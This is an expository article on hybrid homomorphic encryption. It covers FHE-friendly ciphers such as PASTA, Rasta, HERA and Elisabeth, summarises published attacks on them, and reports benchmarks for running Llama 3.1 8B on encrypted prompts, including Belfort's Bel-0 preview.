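When a server bootstraps a TFHE ciphertext, it can apply a lookup table in the same operation. The computation a cipher needs therefore depends mainly on its number of lookups. Elisabeth, a 2022 cipher, takes advantage of this. For each keystream number, it selects part of the key at random, shuffles it and adds public random values. It then passes small groups of the results through a fixed function made of additions and table lookups, and adds up the outputs.

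Elisabeth-4 works on 4-bit integers, which suits neural networks that use coarsely rounded numbers but few other uses. It isn't especially fast either. According to Dobraunig and colleagues, Elisabeth's designers found that PASTA-4 on one processor thread had 1.26 times the throughput of Elisabeth-4 on 48 threads.

Newer designs for TFHE remain slow. Transistor, a cipher that works modulo 17, can transcipher just over 60 bits per second on a standard processor, according to an announcement carried by IACR (2025), the international association of cryptographers. At that rate, a 1,000-character prompt would take about two minutes.

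The table compares the main designs at 128-bit security. It includes Chaghri, a 2022 cipher for BGV that processes bits in groups of 63.

| Cipher | Homomorphic scheme | Data | Rounds | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | BGV, TFHE, CKKS | bits | 10 | about 40 |
| LowMC | BFV, BGV, TFHE | bits | 14 | 14 |
| Rasta | BFV, BGV, TFHE | bits | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |
| Agrasta | BFV, BGV, TFHE | bits | 4 | 4 |
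| Chaghri | BGV | groups of 63 bits | 8 | 16 |
| PASTA-3 | BFV, BGV | integers | 3 | 4 |
| PASTA-4 | BFV, BGV | integers | 4 | 5 |
| HERA | BFV, then CKKS | rounded real numbers | 5 | 10 |
| Rubato | BFV, then CKKS | rounded real numbers with noise | 2, 3 or 5 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| Elisabeth-4 | TFHE | 4-bit integers | none | not a constraint |

### The record of attacks

Nobody can prove that a practical cipher of this kind is secure, so confidence in it grows as skilled people try to break it and fail. AES has withstood about 25 years of such attempts, while most of the ciphers in the table are less than ten years old and have faced far fewer attempts.

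Several of these ciphers have failed. LowMC's designers had to revise its parameters after algebraic attacks. In 2021, cryptanalysts broke Agrasta with an attack that exploits the χ step. Dobraunig and colleagues point out that the attack does not work on PASTA, which has no χ step. They describe only Agrasta as broken, but Abdinasibfar and colleagues also list the full-sized Rasta as vulnerable.

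Soon after Chaghri was published, other researchers found an attack on it that runs in practical time. Resisting the attack by adding rounds would have required at least 14 instead of eight, making Chaghri about as slow as AES. The researchers who found the attack proposed a modification that kept the eight rounds and roughly the same speed, and Chaghri's designers adopted it.

Linearisation, the standard attack on ciphers of low degree, broke Elisabeth-4. The attacker writes each known keystream value as a polynomial in the key and treats every product of key numbers, such as k₁k₂, as a new unknown. Once there are as many equations as unknowns, the attacker can find the key by ordinary elimination. Elisabeth's designers have since published a patch.

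Rubato is weak for some choices of modulus. Cryptanalysts found that they could get past its noise by brute force and then recover the key through linearisation. The attack works for at least a quarter of possible moduli, none of them prime. Packing in BFV requires a prime modulus, so the attack would not apply to a system that uses the conversion described above.

*Algebraic Attack on FHE-Friendly Cipher HERA Using Multiple Collisions* (Liu, Kalam and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker looks for blocks where parts of the randomised round keys happen to match. These matches let the attacker remove the last nonlinear step. The attack threatens some versions of HERA with 192-bit and 256-bit security but not the 128-bit version, for which finding enough matches takes too much work.

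In *Cryptanalysis of TFHE-friendly Cipher FRAST*, Bak, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that FRAST, a cipher presented at a conference the same year, has more than 2¹²⁸ weak keys with which every ciphertext leaks one bit of the message. They also tried to extend the attack to ordinary keys, but their experiments indicated that it does not work as expected. In *Reassessing the Security of LPN-C and its HHE-Oriented Variants*, Dunkelman, Einsele and colleagues (2026) examined a family of ciphers that protect bits with random noise, and found some parameter sets weaker than previously estimated and others stronger.

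In their survey of 13 ciphers, Abdinasibfar and colleagues mark eight as vulnerable to algebraic attacks. This count overstates the current risk because it includes ciphers whose designers have since repaired or replaced them. But a cipher may be marked resistant only because its designers claim it is. Abdinasibfar and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses lie mainly in the individual ciphers and don't threaten the hybrid approach. An operator and its clients could replace a broken cipher and keep the rest of the system.

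### Attacks on the user's device

A mathematically sound cipher can still leak its key through the device that runs it. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker who records it during many encryptions can guess part of the key, predict the variations each guess would produce and check which guess fits best. Aikata, Czuprynko and colleagues recovered a HERA key from as few as 40 such recordings (*Attacking and Securing Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Against Power Analysis*, 2025). Pace, Pelletier and Vaudenay needed 35,000 to recover the 2,048-bit key of Elisabeth-b4 (*Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Resistance to Side-Channel Attacks*, 2026). This difference doesn't show that Elisabeth-b4 is safer, because such results depend heavily on the device and the measuring equipment.

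The usual defence is masking. The device splits each secret number into two random shares that add up to it, so neither share alone reveals the number, and computes on the shares separately. Addition is easy this way, but each multiplication of secret values needs fresh randomness. Aikata and colleagues developed masking for HERA and also applied it to PASTA.

Malal, Tosun and colleagues (2026), in *From PQC to HHE*, built the first version of PASTA that combines masking with hardware acceleration. They reused a chip design for post-quantum cryptography, whose hashing and arithmetic circuits also suit PASTA, and added no PASTA-specific circuits. The masked version ran almost ten times as fast as masked software on the same processor core. In 100,000 recordings, the masked multiplication showed no first-order leakage, the kind an attacker can detect by examining each moment of a recording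 separately. Two-share masking does not protect against attacks that combine several moments.

Attackers can also disturb a device during encryption and compare the faulty output with a correct one. Abdinasibfar and colleagues report that one such attack, SASTA, recovers PASTA's full key and extends to Rasta and HERA. The noise in Rubato's keystream protects it from SASTA.

All these attacks require access to the device or its immediate surroundings, which the operator of a hosted model doesn't normally have. Someone who gets hold of an unlocked phone can read the chat without attacking the cipher. Physical attacks are a greater concern for sensors and medical devices that work unattended.

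### How much safety margin is left?

The mathematical attacks on these ciphers mostly exploit the low depth that makes them useful, because low depth means low-degree equations, which are easier to solve. In PASTA-3, for example, two squarings and one cubing give polynomials of degree 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 in the key. Dobraunig and colleagues calculate that with a key of 207 numbers, linearisation would produce about 2⁶⁴ unknowns. Solving for these would take at least the square of that number of steps, or 2¹²⁸, which was their security target. They then added 20 percent to the key length as a safety margin and rounded up to 256 numbers. By the same formula, this raises the minimum to about 2¹³⁵ steps, roughly 150 times the target.

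That margin would disappear if someone could bypass even one nonlinear step. An attacker who knew all 256 numbers of PASTA-3's final state, instead of the 128 that become keystream, could undo the last matrices, which are public, and the cubing, which is reversible. This would leave equations of degree 4, which linearisation could solve in about 2⁵⁵ steps, feasible on present computers. Discarding half of the state prevents this, so PASTA's security depends on nobody finding a substitute for the missing half.

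The designers defend the small margin on several grounds. Fresh matrices for every block rule out statistical attacks, so the rounds only have to withstand algebraic ones. The designers tested small versions of PASTA and found almost as many different products in the equations as the formula predicts, so an attacker can't expect an unusually simple system. They also assumed that attackers can solve equations faster than practical methods allow. Finally, linearising PASTA-3 would take about 2⁶⁰ blocks of known keystream from a single key, far more than any user could send.

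These arguments are convincing for the attacks the designers considered, but they can't rule out an unforeseen shortcut. Such shortcuts broke Agrasta, Chaghri and Elisabeth-4, though none has broken PASTA so far. Rubato's estimated security margin is almost zero. Ha and colleagues estimate that the best attacks on two of its three 128-bit versions take 2¹²⁸·¹ steps, although they too assumed a very efficient attacker.

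If a cipher is broken years later, an operator that stored the symmetric ciphertexts could read old prompts, and switching to a new cipher would not protect what users had already sent. Users who need long-lasting secrecy therefore have good reason to prefer a cipher with a longer record of resisting attack, even if it requires more computation on the server.

That option is most realistic in TFHE, where depth is less of an obstacle. The AES circuit described earlier is one example. *PETCHA* (Guimarães, Jacob and Pereira, 2026) uses ChaCha, a stream cipher that already protects much web traffic. *Trivial Transciphering With Trivium and TFHE* (Balenbois, Orfila and Smart) uses Trivium, a general-purpose stream cipher from 2008, and Kreyvium, a strengthened variant. BFV and BGV offer fewer choices for now. Dobraunig and colleagues expect that faster bootstrapping, perhaps with dedicated hardware,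 would let designers worry less about depth and give their ciphers more rounds.

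## Can a large language model run on an encrypted prompt?

A small one can, but slowly. On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, released a public preview called Bel-0. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, on encrypted prompts. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives its speed as about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact figure of 1.7.

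The hybrid split doesn't affect this part of the work, which begins once transciphering is finished.

### What a transformer asks of CKKS

Llama is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. It first splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Lim and colleagues note that in existing work on private inference, the client does both steps before encryption. Llama-3-8B turns each token into 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 128 tokens becomes 524,288 numbers. With one number per slot, these fill 16 CKKS ciphertexts of 32,768 slots each.

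These numbers then pass through 32 layers with the same structure. In each layer, an attention step updates each token's numbers using information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

| Part of the layer | Ordinary computation | Computation under CKKS |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divide a token's numbers by their root mean square | Rotations to sum the squares, a polynomial for the inverse square root |
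| Queries, keys and values | Multiply by three weight matrices | Encrypted numbers times readable weights |
| Attention scores | Multiply queries by keys | Ciphertext times ciphertext |
| Softmax | Turn scores into proportions | Polynomials, squarings and sums |
| Weighted average | Multiply proportions by values | Ciphertext times ciphertext |
| Feed-forward step | Three weight matrices and a function called SiLU | Encrypted numbers times readable weights, a polynomial for SiLU |

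Matrix multiplication normally multiplies the input by each row of weights and adds up the results, but a server can't add two slots of the same ciphertext without rotating it. The server therefore reads the weights along diagonals that wrap around the edges of the matrix. Suppose the encrypted input is (1, 2, 3) and the weight matrix has the rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9).

| Encrypted input, rotated | Diagonal of the weights | Product, slot by slot |
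|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (1, 5, 9) | (1, 10, 27) |
| (2, 3, 1) | (2, 6, 7) | (4, 18, 7) |
| (3, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 8) | (9, 4, 16) |
| Sum | | (14, 32, 50) |

The sum is the correct matrix product. It took two rotations, used up one level and never multiplied one ciphertext by another.

A matrix 4,096 wide would need 4,095 rotations this way. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) count 252 with a standard shortcut that reuses rotated copies. Their system for generating text under encryption, *Cachemir*, uses a layout that needs only 52. A single token fills just an eighth of the slots, so they fill the rest with interleaved copies of it, and each operation does more useful work. In their test on a processor, with four levels left, this cut the time for one product from 26 seconds to 1.3.

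Even with unencrypted weights, the server has to arrange each diagonal and encode it as a polynomial before multiplying. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the layout of THOR, a system built for a much smaller model. One layer took 59 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), including 28 seconds to prepare the weights. The layout needed 425,984 separately encoded pieces per layer because the same weights had to be encoded again for different parts of the input. Their system, Themis, arranges the data so that one encoded diagonal can be used with several ciphertexts.

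### Softmax with numbers

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. CKKS supports neither exponentials nor division, so the server must approximate both with polynomials.

A polynomial can approximate a function only over a limited interval. The quadratic 0.996 + 0.924x + 0.296x² stays within 0.005 of eˣ between −1.1 and 0, but at x = −4 it gives 2.04 instead of 0.018. A wider interval needs a higher-degree polynomial, which uses up more levels. Under the bound Fan and colleagues use, an interval twice as long may need twice the degree.

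They therefore shrink the scores until a short interval is enough, and use an identity to scale the result back up:

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / (softmax(x)₁² + … + softmax(x)ₙ²).

For the scores 4, 2 and 0, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Subtract the largest score, which doesn't change the proportions. This gives 0, −2 and −4.
2. Divide by four to get 0, −0.5 and −1, which all lie in the quadratic's interval.
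3. Apply the quadratic to get 0.996, 0.608 and 0.368.
4. Square these and divide by the sum of the squares, 1.497. This gives 0.663, 0.247 and 0.090, close to the softmax of 0, −1 and −2.
5. Square and divide once more to get 0.864, 0.120 and 0.016.

With only a quadratic and two rounds of squaring, the largest error is 0.003. For 128 tokens, the polynomial has to cover the range from −4.85 to 0, and a wider range of scores only requires more rounds of squaring.

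Steps 4 and 5 still contain a division. The server replaces it with another polynomial that approximates one over the square root of the sum, then multiplies every entry by the result and squares the product. Each row of scores has only one sum, so the server can collect the sums in a small ciphertext and run the computationally intensive polynomial, and the bootstrapping it requires, only on that ciphertext.

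In step 1, the server can't see which score is largest, so it subtracts a fixed estimate, which the operator obtains beforehand by running the unencrypted model on sample text. A prompt with unusually large scores could fall outside the polynomial's interval and produce nonsense, as the quadratic did at −4. Fan and colleagues widen their measured intervals by a fifth as a precaution. They found similar ranges in two collections of general English text, although some positions in the model differed. That is reasonable evidence for ordinary prose, but little evidence about computer code or other languages.

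A few numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest, and they would widen the interval for every slot. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) combined two remedies from ordinary models. The operator adds a fixed public prefix to each prompt to absorb the extreme values that the opening tokens tend to cause, and computes the prefix's effects in advance without encryption. Before any prompt arrives, the operator also multiplies the weights by matrices that spread large values over many positions, which adds nothing to the encrypted computation.

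Fan and colleagues tested how accurate the polynomials have to be by adding random errors to an unencrypted model and measuring how well it still predicted text. Errors of up to 0.0023 in the exponentials, SiLU and normalisation made no noticeable difference, although earlier work had aimed for about 0.0002. In a trial with SiLU, a tolerance of 0.0038 let them cut the average degree of the polynomials from 64 to 31. Random errors are only a stand-in for the systematic error of a real polynomial, so Fan and colleagues recommend checking the finished model as well.

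TFHE's lookup tables would avoid approximation in the nonlinear layers. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) presents TIGER, a system that applies these tables to large batches of numbers at once. But CKKS remains better suited to the matrix products.

### Bootstrapping in every layer

Yu and colleagues use parameters that leave 13 levels after each bootstrapping, which itself consumes another 15. A single layer needs more than 13 levels, so they refresh ciphertexts for the softmax, the projection after attention, the SiLU function and the layer's final normalisation. On a GPU, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that a layer needs for one token. On a CPU, it takes three quarters of the time.

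The operator can save time by choosing where to bootstrap. A ciphertext with more levels is larger and slower to work on, so refreshing one fully before doing simple work wastes time. Yu and colleagues showed that a server should generally wait until the levels run out, then restore only as many as the next steps need. Computing the queries, keys and values took 13.2 seconds on their processor at a high level and 4.0 seconds at level four.

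A single bootstrapping does not speed up in proportion to the number of GPUs. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one took 18.8 milliseconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, and 11.5 milliseconds on eight. The GPUs have to exchange data during the operation and spend part of the time waiting for each other. Eight GPUs speed up the processing of a whole prompt by more, because a prompt fills many ciphertexts that can be bootstrapped in parallel.

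### Remembering the prompt and choosing the next token

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Ordinary systems cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Under encryption, the cache consists of ciphertexts, and previous layouts assumed a fixed length, so adding a token disrupted them. Yu and colleagues designed a layout that lets the server append each new token with almost no extra computation.

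Adding a cache alone made the computation 28 times as fast as with MOAI, a 2025 system that reduces the number of layout changes between steps. From operation counts, they estimated that producing one token of Llama-3-8B on their processor without a cache would take more than eight days with MOAI and nearly 12 days with THOR. These comparisons somewhat favor the newer system because THOR wasn't designed to generate text, but the cache clearly helps.

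Encrypted inference also takes up memory. The encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens occupies about 17 gigabytes, and the encoded weights take hundreds more. A GPU with 80 gigabytes can't hold all of that, so the server has to fetch or encode some weights while the model runs. TurboFHE, a compiler by You and colleagues, automatically selects which data to keep on each GPU and which to stream in.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 in Llama 3. The server can send the encrypted scores to the client, which decrypts them, picks a token and returns it encrypted, but the client then has to take part in generating every token. Alternatively, the server can pick the token under encryption, as Bel-0 does according to *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026).

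The server needs the new token's embedding to continue, but it can't look up a row of the table without knowing which token it chose. It can work with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with the embeddings (2, 5), (7, 1) and (4, 4). If the encrypted one-hot vector is (0, 1, 0), multiplying it by the table gives

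0 × (2, 5) + 1 × (7, 1) + 0 × (4, 4) = (7, 1).

The server has fetched the second row, but the encryption hides which row it was. To do this, the server must multiply every number in the table, about 525 million in Llama-3-8B, whereas an unencrypted model reads only one row.

Repeating the squaring from the softmax example is one way to make a one-hot vector. Starting from 0.864, 0.120 and 0.016, another round gives 0.981, 0.019 and 0.000, and one more gives 1.000, 0.000 and 0.000 to three decimals. Two tokens with nearly equal scores need more rounds to separate, and each round uses up levels.

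### From minutes per sentence to seconds per token

Small neural networks can already run on encrypted data with Google's HEIR compiler. Kun also ran a group of networks that detect unusual computer traffic, which took 30 seconds on one processor thread. In the fraud detector described earlier, the first matrix product took 1.2 of the 2 seconds, and encryption reduced precision by about two bits. Developers still have to prepare a trained model by hand before HEIR can compile it.

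Research on encrypted transformers began with models like BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. BERT classifies a text or fills in gaps in it, which takes only one pass through the layers. THOR, an encrypted inference system, took about ten minutes for such a pass on one A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. Lim and colleagues list THOR, Tricycle and Powerformer as examples of complete encrypted inference. Yu and colleagues describe Powerformer's main change as a better way to multiply two encrypted matrices. *EncryptedLLM* moved on to GPT-2, an early text generator, and timed one pass on a GPU.

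You et al. later ran THOR's published method through TurboFHE without changing its packing, polynomials or encryption parameters. BERT-Base took 24.6 seconds on a single A100. Better software alone made it more than 24 times as fast on the same kind of GPU. Eight consumer graphics cards took 8.1 seconds.

The table compares this with results for Llama. Processing a prompt and generating a token are separate tasks, so their times aren't interchangeable. Sylph is an academic system for Llama. Its code isn't public, and You et al. rebuilt the system from its description.

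| System | Model and task | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base, one pass | one A100 | 602 s | You and colleagues |
| TurboFHE, THOR's method | BERT-Base, one pass | one A100 | 24.6 s | You and colleagues |
| TurboFHE, THOR's method | BERT-Base, one pass | eight H100s | 4.9 s | You and colleagues |
| THOR's method, adapted | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | one H100 | 1,652 s | Fan and colleagues |
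| Themis | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | one H100 | 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Sylph | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | one RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s | You and colleagues |
| TurboFHE, Sylph's method | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | one H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
| TurboFHE, Sylph's method | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | eight H100s | 25.3 s | You and colleagues |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B, each new token | one A100 | 97 s | Yu and colleagues |
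| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B, first token | eight B200s | 4.8 s | Faisal |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B, each further token | eight B200s | 0.6 s | Belfort |

The 97 seconds for Cachemir is an estimate for a complete run, because Yu and colleagues timed its parts separately and added them up. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers in sequence, but their time excludes the client's preparation and encryption of the prompt. Even with these qualifications, a model some 70 times the size of BERT-Base now processes a prompt faster than BERT-Base did with THOR.

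Accuracy has held up better than speed. Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B with their approximations matched the original model to two decimal places at predicting Wikipedia text. On a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it scored 71.6 percent and the original scored 71.3 percent, a difference too small to matter.

All these prompts are short. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* reduces the computation needed for longer ones by encrypting only the private part, assuming that much of a long prompt, such as standard instructions, is public. The reduction is smaller in attention than in the rest of the model, because any score that involves an encrypted token is also encrypted. If 100 private tokens follow 1,000 public ones, attention involves about 105,000 encrypted pairs of tokens, compared with about 5,000 for the private tokens alone. The system therefore avoids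 almost all bootstrapping in the attention step, apart from the softmax.

### Bel-0

Bel-0 runs all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B under CKKS with the model's original weights, on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. A 100-token answer takes about a minute. A prompt can have up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. The prompt and answer together can have up to 513 tokens. At 1.7 tokens per second, the longest possible answer to a full prompt would take almost four minutes.

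Belfort attributes the length limit mainly to the encrypted cache, which grows with every token and must stay in GPU memory. To lift the limit, the company would have to split the prompt and the cache across several ciphertexts, adapt the attention step to work across them and retune the precision of its algorithms. The same limit rules out follow-up questions, because the server would have to process the earlier conversation again as part of the prompt.

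The eight GPUs serve one user at a time, which makes each answer expensive. According to 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026), WIRED put the cost at more than 600 times that of an ordinary language model and the speed at about one seventieth. Ordinary services lower their costs by processing many users' requests together. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. At that rate, a 100-token answer would cost about 3.6 cents. Belfort plans to offer this shared service in 2027.

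Encryption hardly changes what the model writes. Faisal reports that in a comparison over 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model in 0.028 percent of cases, or about 85 tokens. WIRED got some wrong answers, for instance about restaurants in a Brooklyn neighbourhood, but given this comparison, the likelier cause is the small underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B. Even without encryption, it lacks the knowledge and reasoning of a leading model.

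De Poorter, the company's chief executive, describes Bel-0 as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Fan and colleagues had already run a prompt through every layer of a model of this size in September, so Bel-0 is first only if the claim means running the whole process, from prompt to finished answer, as a service that outsiders can use. The gain in speed is easier to accept. Faisal puts Sylph at 0.083 tokens per second, which makes Bel-0 about 20 times as fast, though some of the speedup probably comes from using eight recent GPUs.

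Belfort recommends Bel-0 for work that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight. Its speed suits such work, but its prompt limit of 100 words is currently too short for most documents that need summarising. The company also tells people to use only test data for now, because all users of the preview share one secret key.

Belfort's next model, Bel-1, is due in 2027. Faisal reports that it will have 27 billion parameters and fewer, wider layers than usual. This suits homomorphic encryption because the server can do the work within a layer in parallel but must run the layers, and their bootstrappings, one after another. Belfort plans a later model, Bel-2, with 70 billion parameters. It also plans its own hardware and forecasts that by 2029 encrypted AI will cost less than running a model in-house.

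Academic results make further large speed gains plausible, but the 2029 forecast depends on chips that Belfort has not yet released. A model with 70 billion parameters also has almost nine times as many weights as the present one, which would offset part of any speed gain. The largest current models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to 4Nieuws, citing WIRED.

### Letting the client do the hard part

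Most of the difficulty comes from a few non-linear functions that the client could compute almost instantly. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFHIRE, a system in which the client computes these functions between the server's layers. This is the other sense of "hybrid" mentioned earlier. The client encrypts its results afresh each time, so the server never has to bootstrap.

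In the image-recognition networks that Biswas and colleagues tested, bootstrapping took 63 to 82 percent of the time under Orion, a leading system that runs entirely on the server. SAFHIRE was up to 7.6 times as fast as Orion, even with data transfer included. SAFHIRE transferred as much as 499 megabytes for one image with ResNet-18, compared with about half a megabyte for a Bel-0 request. At 1.25 megabytes per second, a connection speed they used in their tests, that transfer would take more than six minutes.

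The client also sees the intermediate results, from which it might reconstruct the operator's weights. To limit this, SAFHIRE's server shuffles each layer's results in a secret order before sending them. A dishonest client could recover at most the weights in scrambled order. If the server also unshuffles its inputs while they are still encrypted, the client could recover at most the weights' overall distribution. An operator that has spent heavily on a model might still find either leak unacceptable.

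This arrangement would be even harder to use with language models. A Llama layer has four non-linear stages (two normalisations, the softmax and SiLU), so 32 layers would need about 128 exchanges with the client for every token. If each round trip took 50 milliseconds, the network delay alone would be 6.4 seconds per token, about ten times what Bel-0 now needs for the entire computation.

Other interactive systems hide the intermediate results from both the client and the server. They use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and multi-party computation, in which client and server each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing on its own, for the other operations. Converting between the two forms causes much of the traffic. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) merged neighbouring operations to reduce the number of conversions, and cut traffic for BERT and GPT-2 to a twenty-first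 of what BOLT, an earlier system, needed. The client still has to stay connected and compute throughout, which is a poor fit for the phones and sensors whose workload hybrid homomorphic encryption was meant to reduce.

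## What does the hybrid split save, and what does it cost?

The hybrid split shortens the upload but lengthens the server's work. Dobraunig and colleagues measured both effects on one complete task. The client holds a secret list of 200 numbers of 60 bits each, such as sensor readings. The server multiplies the list by a 200 × 200 matrix, adds a vector and squares every entry. It repeats these steps with a second matrix, then applies a third matrix and vector without squaring. The task is structured like a small, untrained three-layer neural network.

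The client sent 1,000 such lists, and the server combined the results before replying. Everything ran on one processor thread with the SEAL library. Timing began after setup, when the server already held the evaluation keys and the encrypted symmetric key. The table also gives results for seeded LWE encryption, an alternative way to shorten the upload.

| | Plain HE | Hybrid with PASTA-3 | Seeded LWE |
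|---|---|---|---|
| Client's encryption time | 59 s | 16 s | 4,229 s |
| Client's memory | 550 MB | 5 MB | 361 MB |
| Upload | 7.4 GB | 1.5 MB | 22 MB |
| Server's computing time | 61,900 s | 669,400 s | 165,900 s |
| Server's memory | 2.2 GB | 23 GB | 28 GB |
| Response | 987 kB | 2,097 kB | 987 kB |

With PASTA, the upload shrank by a factor of more than 4,900, to exactly the size of the data. The server took almost 11 times as long, nearly eight days instead of 17 hours. The response doubled in size because the cipher requires larger parameters, which make every ciphertext bigger.

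Dobraunig and colleagues give 5 megabits per second as the average upload speed on American 4G networks. At that speed, 7.4 GB takes 3.3 hours to send and 1.5 MB takes 2.4 seconds. The hybrid split therefore saves a little over three hours of uploading but adds a week of computing. For a single list, it saves 12 seconds of uploading and adds about ten minutes of computing. The time saved would equal the time added only on a connection of about 0.1 megabits per second.

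The server can make up some of this by processing the 1,000 lists in parallel, since they don't depend on each other. If it split them among about 50 threads with no loss of efficiency, the extra computing would take no longer than the upload it replaced. The operator would still pay for all the processor time.

The device does far better with the hybrid scheme than with plain HE. It finishes in 18 seconds and can then switch off its radio, whereas with plain HE it would transmit for hours. Its memory use falls from 550 MB, more than many small devices have, to 5 MB. The hybrid client also needs no random noise to encrypt its data, while the plain HE client had to draw 65.5 million random values. Dobraunig and colleagues point out that constrained devices often lack a reliable source of randomness.

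The factor of 4,900 is close to a worst case for plain HE, because the client put only 200 numbers in each homomorphic ciphertext, which had room for 32,768. A sensor that could wait until it had 163 lists could send them all in one ciphertext, which would be about 30 times as large as its contents. The hybrid upload also wastes space when the readings are small. PASTA encrypts numbers of a fixed size, here 60 bits, so even a 16-bit reading takes up 60 bits.

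AES would have been even faster for the client, which encrypted all 1,000 lists with it in 0.04 seconds. But the server would have had to do the matrix arithmetic on single bits, at a depth of more than 400, which Dobraunig and colleagues considered infeasible. The response alone would have exceeded 12 GB, since SEAL can't pack bits.

### Sending a seed in place of random numbers

Seeded LWE encryption shortens the upload without a symmetric cipher. In the toy scheme at the start, the digit 3 became the pair (5,931, 1,300), where 1,300 was a random number. If the client produces that number from a seed with a public generator, it can send 5,931 and the seed, and the server can regenerate the 1,300. One seed is enough for any number of messages.

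In LWE encryption (named after the learning with errors problem), each ciphertext consists of one number that encodes the message and thousands of random numbers. The client sends a short seed in place of the random numbers, so it avoids sending nearly the whole ciphertext. The server regenerates the random numbers from the seed and merges many of these small ciphertexts into a packed one. Merging takes little multiplicative depth, so the server can keep the same parameters as in plain HE, and the response stays the same size.

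The remaining number is as long as the ciphertext modulus, which was 881 bits in this test. It carries a 60-bit message, so the upload is almost 15 times as large as the data. Encryption was also slow, taking 70 minutes in all, because the client had to combine thousands of long random numbers with its secret key for every number it sent.

At 5 megabits per second, and assuming that the server starts once the upload is complete, the three methods compare as follows.

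| Method | Client is busy for | Answer is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HE | 3.3 hours | 20.5 hours |
| Seeded LWE | 1.2 hours | 47 hours |
| Hybrid with PASTA-3 | 18 seconds | 186 hours |

Seeded LWE needs a quarter of the server time that PASTA does, so an operator would prefer it wherever the client has a reasonably fast processor and connection. Dobraunig and colleagues recommend the hybrid split for weak devices and slow networks.

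### Heartbeats

Frimpong and colleagues tested their three-party GuardML protocol, which also uses PASTA, on a model trained to sort heartbeats into normal and diseased. The heartbeats come from 1970s recordings of 47 people, and each is a series of 128 measurements. The model's single layer multiplies the measurements by weights and adds up the products. The server sends the layer's encrypted output to the analyst, so it never has to approximate a nonlinear function.

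PASTA works on integers, so Frimpong and colleagues rounded the measurements to integers from 0 to 15 and trained a model with integer weights. The integer model's best test accuracy was 87.1 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for a model that used decimals.

Encryption did not reduce accuracy any further. On 2,000 heartbeats, the integer model was right 87.55 percent of the time with encryption and 87.4 percent without it, a difference of three heartbeats. Frimpong and colleagues credit the noise in the ciphertexts with the extra correct answers. That is hard to believe, because BFV computes exactly and decryption removes the noise. A small difference between the two programs seems a more likely explanation.

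For these 2,000 heartbeats, the client worked for 4.8 seconds and the server, an ordinary desktop computer, worked for 6.7 hours. Without encryption, the server needed 0.27 seconds. A resting heart beats about 2,000 times in half an hour, so checking a recording on this server would take more than 13 times as long as making it.

Almost all of that time went into transciphering. In a separate test of the two-party protocol, with lists of four random numbers and a tiny model, transciphering one list took 11.9 seconds and running the model took 7 milliseconds. That ratio of 1,700 to one would be much lower for a model of realistic size, because the work of transciphering depends mainly on how much data the client sends. But a heartbeat of 128 numbers took the server about as long as a list of four, presumably because each fits into one block of the cipher.

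Frimpong and colleagues also found that the hybrid client uploaded 1.8 MB for 300 lists, while a client using plain BFV uploaded 547.8 MB. For a single list, both uploaded about 1.8 MB, because the hybrid client first has to send its symmetric key as a homomorphic ciphertext. The hybrid scheme would therefore not reduce the upload for a user who only ever asks one question.

As in the PASTA experiment, the plain client sent nearly empty ciphertexts, with four numbers in each. All 1,200 numbers would have fitted into one ciphertext, which would have removed the difference. Even compared with the nearly empty ciphertexts, the split would not have produced an answer sooner at 5 megabits per second, because it would have saved 15 minutes of uploading but transciphering took an hour.

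The encrypted results were also large, at about 2.7 MB per heartbeat, even though the analyst only wanted to know whether each beat was normal. They made up most of the 5.5 GB that the analyst and the server exchanged over 2,000 heartbeats. In the PASTA experiment, the server instead combined the results into one response. A server could do the same for a heart monitor if the user wanted a count of abnormal beats, but it would then have to decide under encryption which beats were abnormal.

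### Faster hardware for the client

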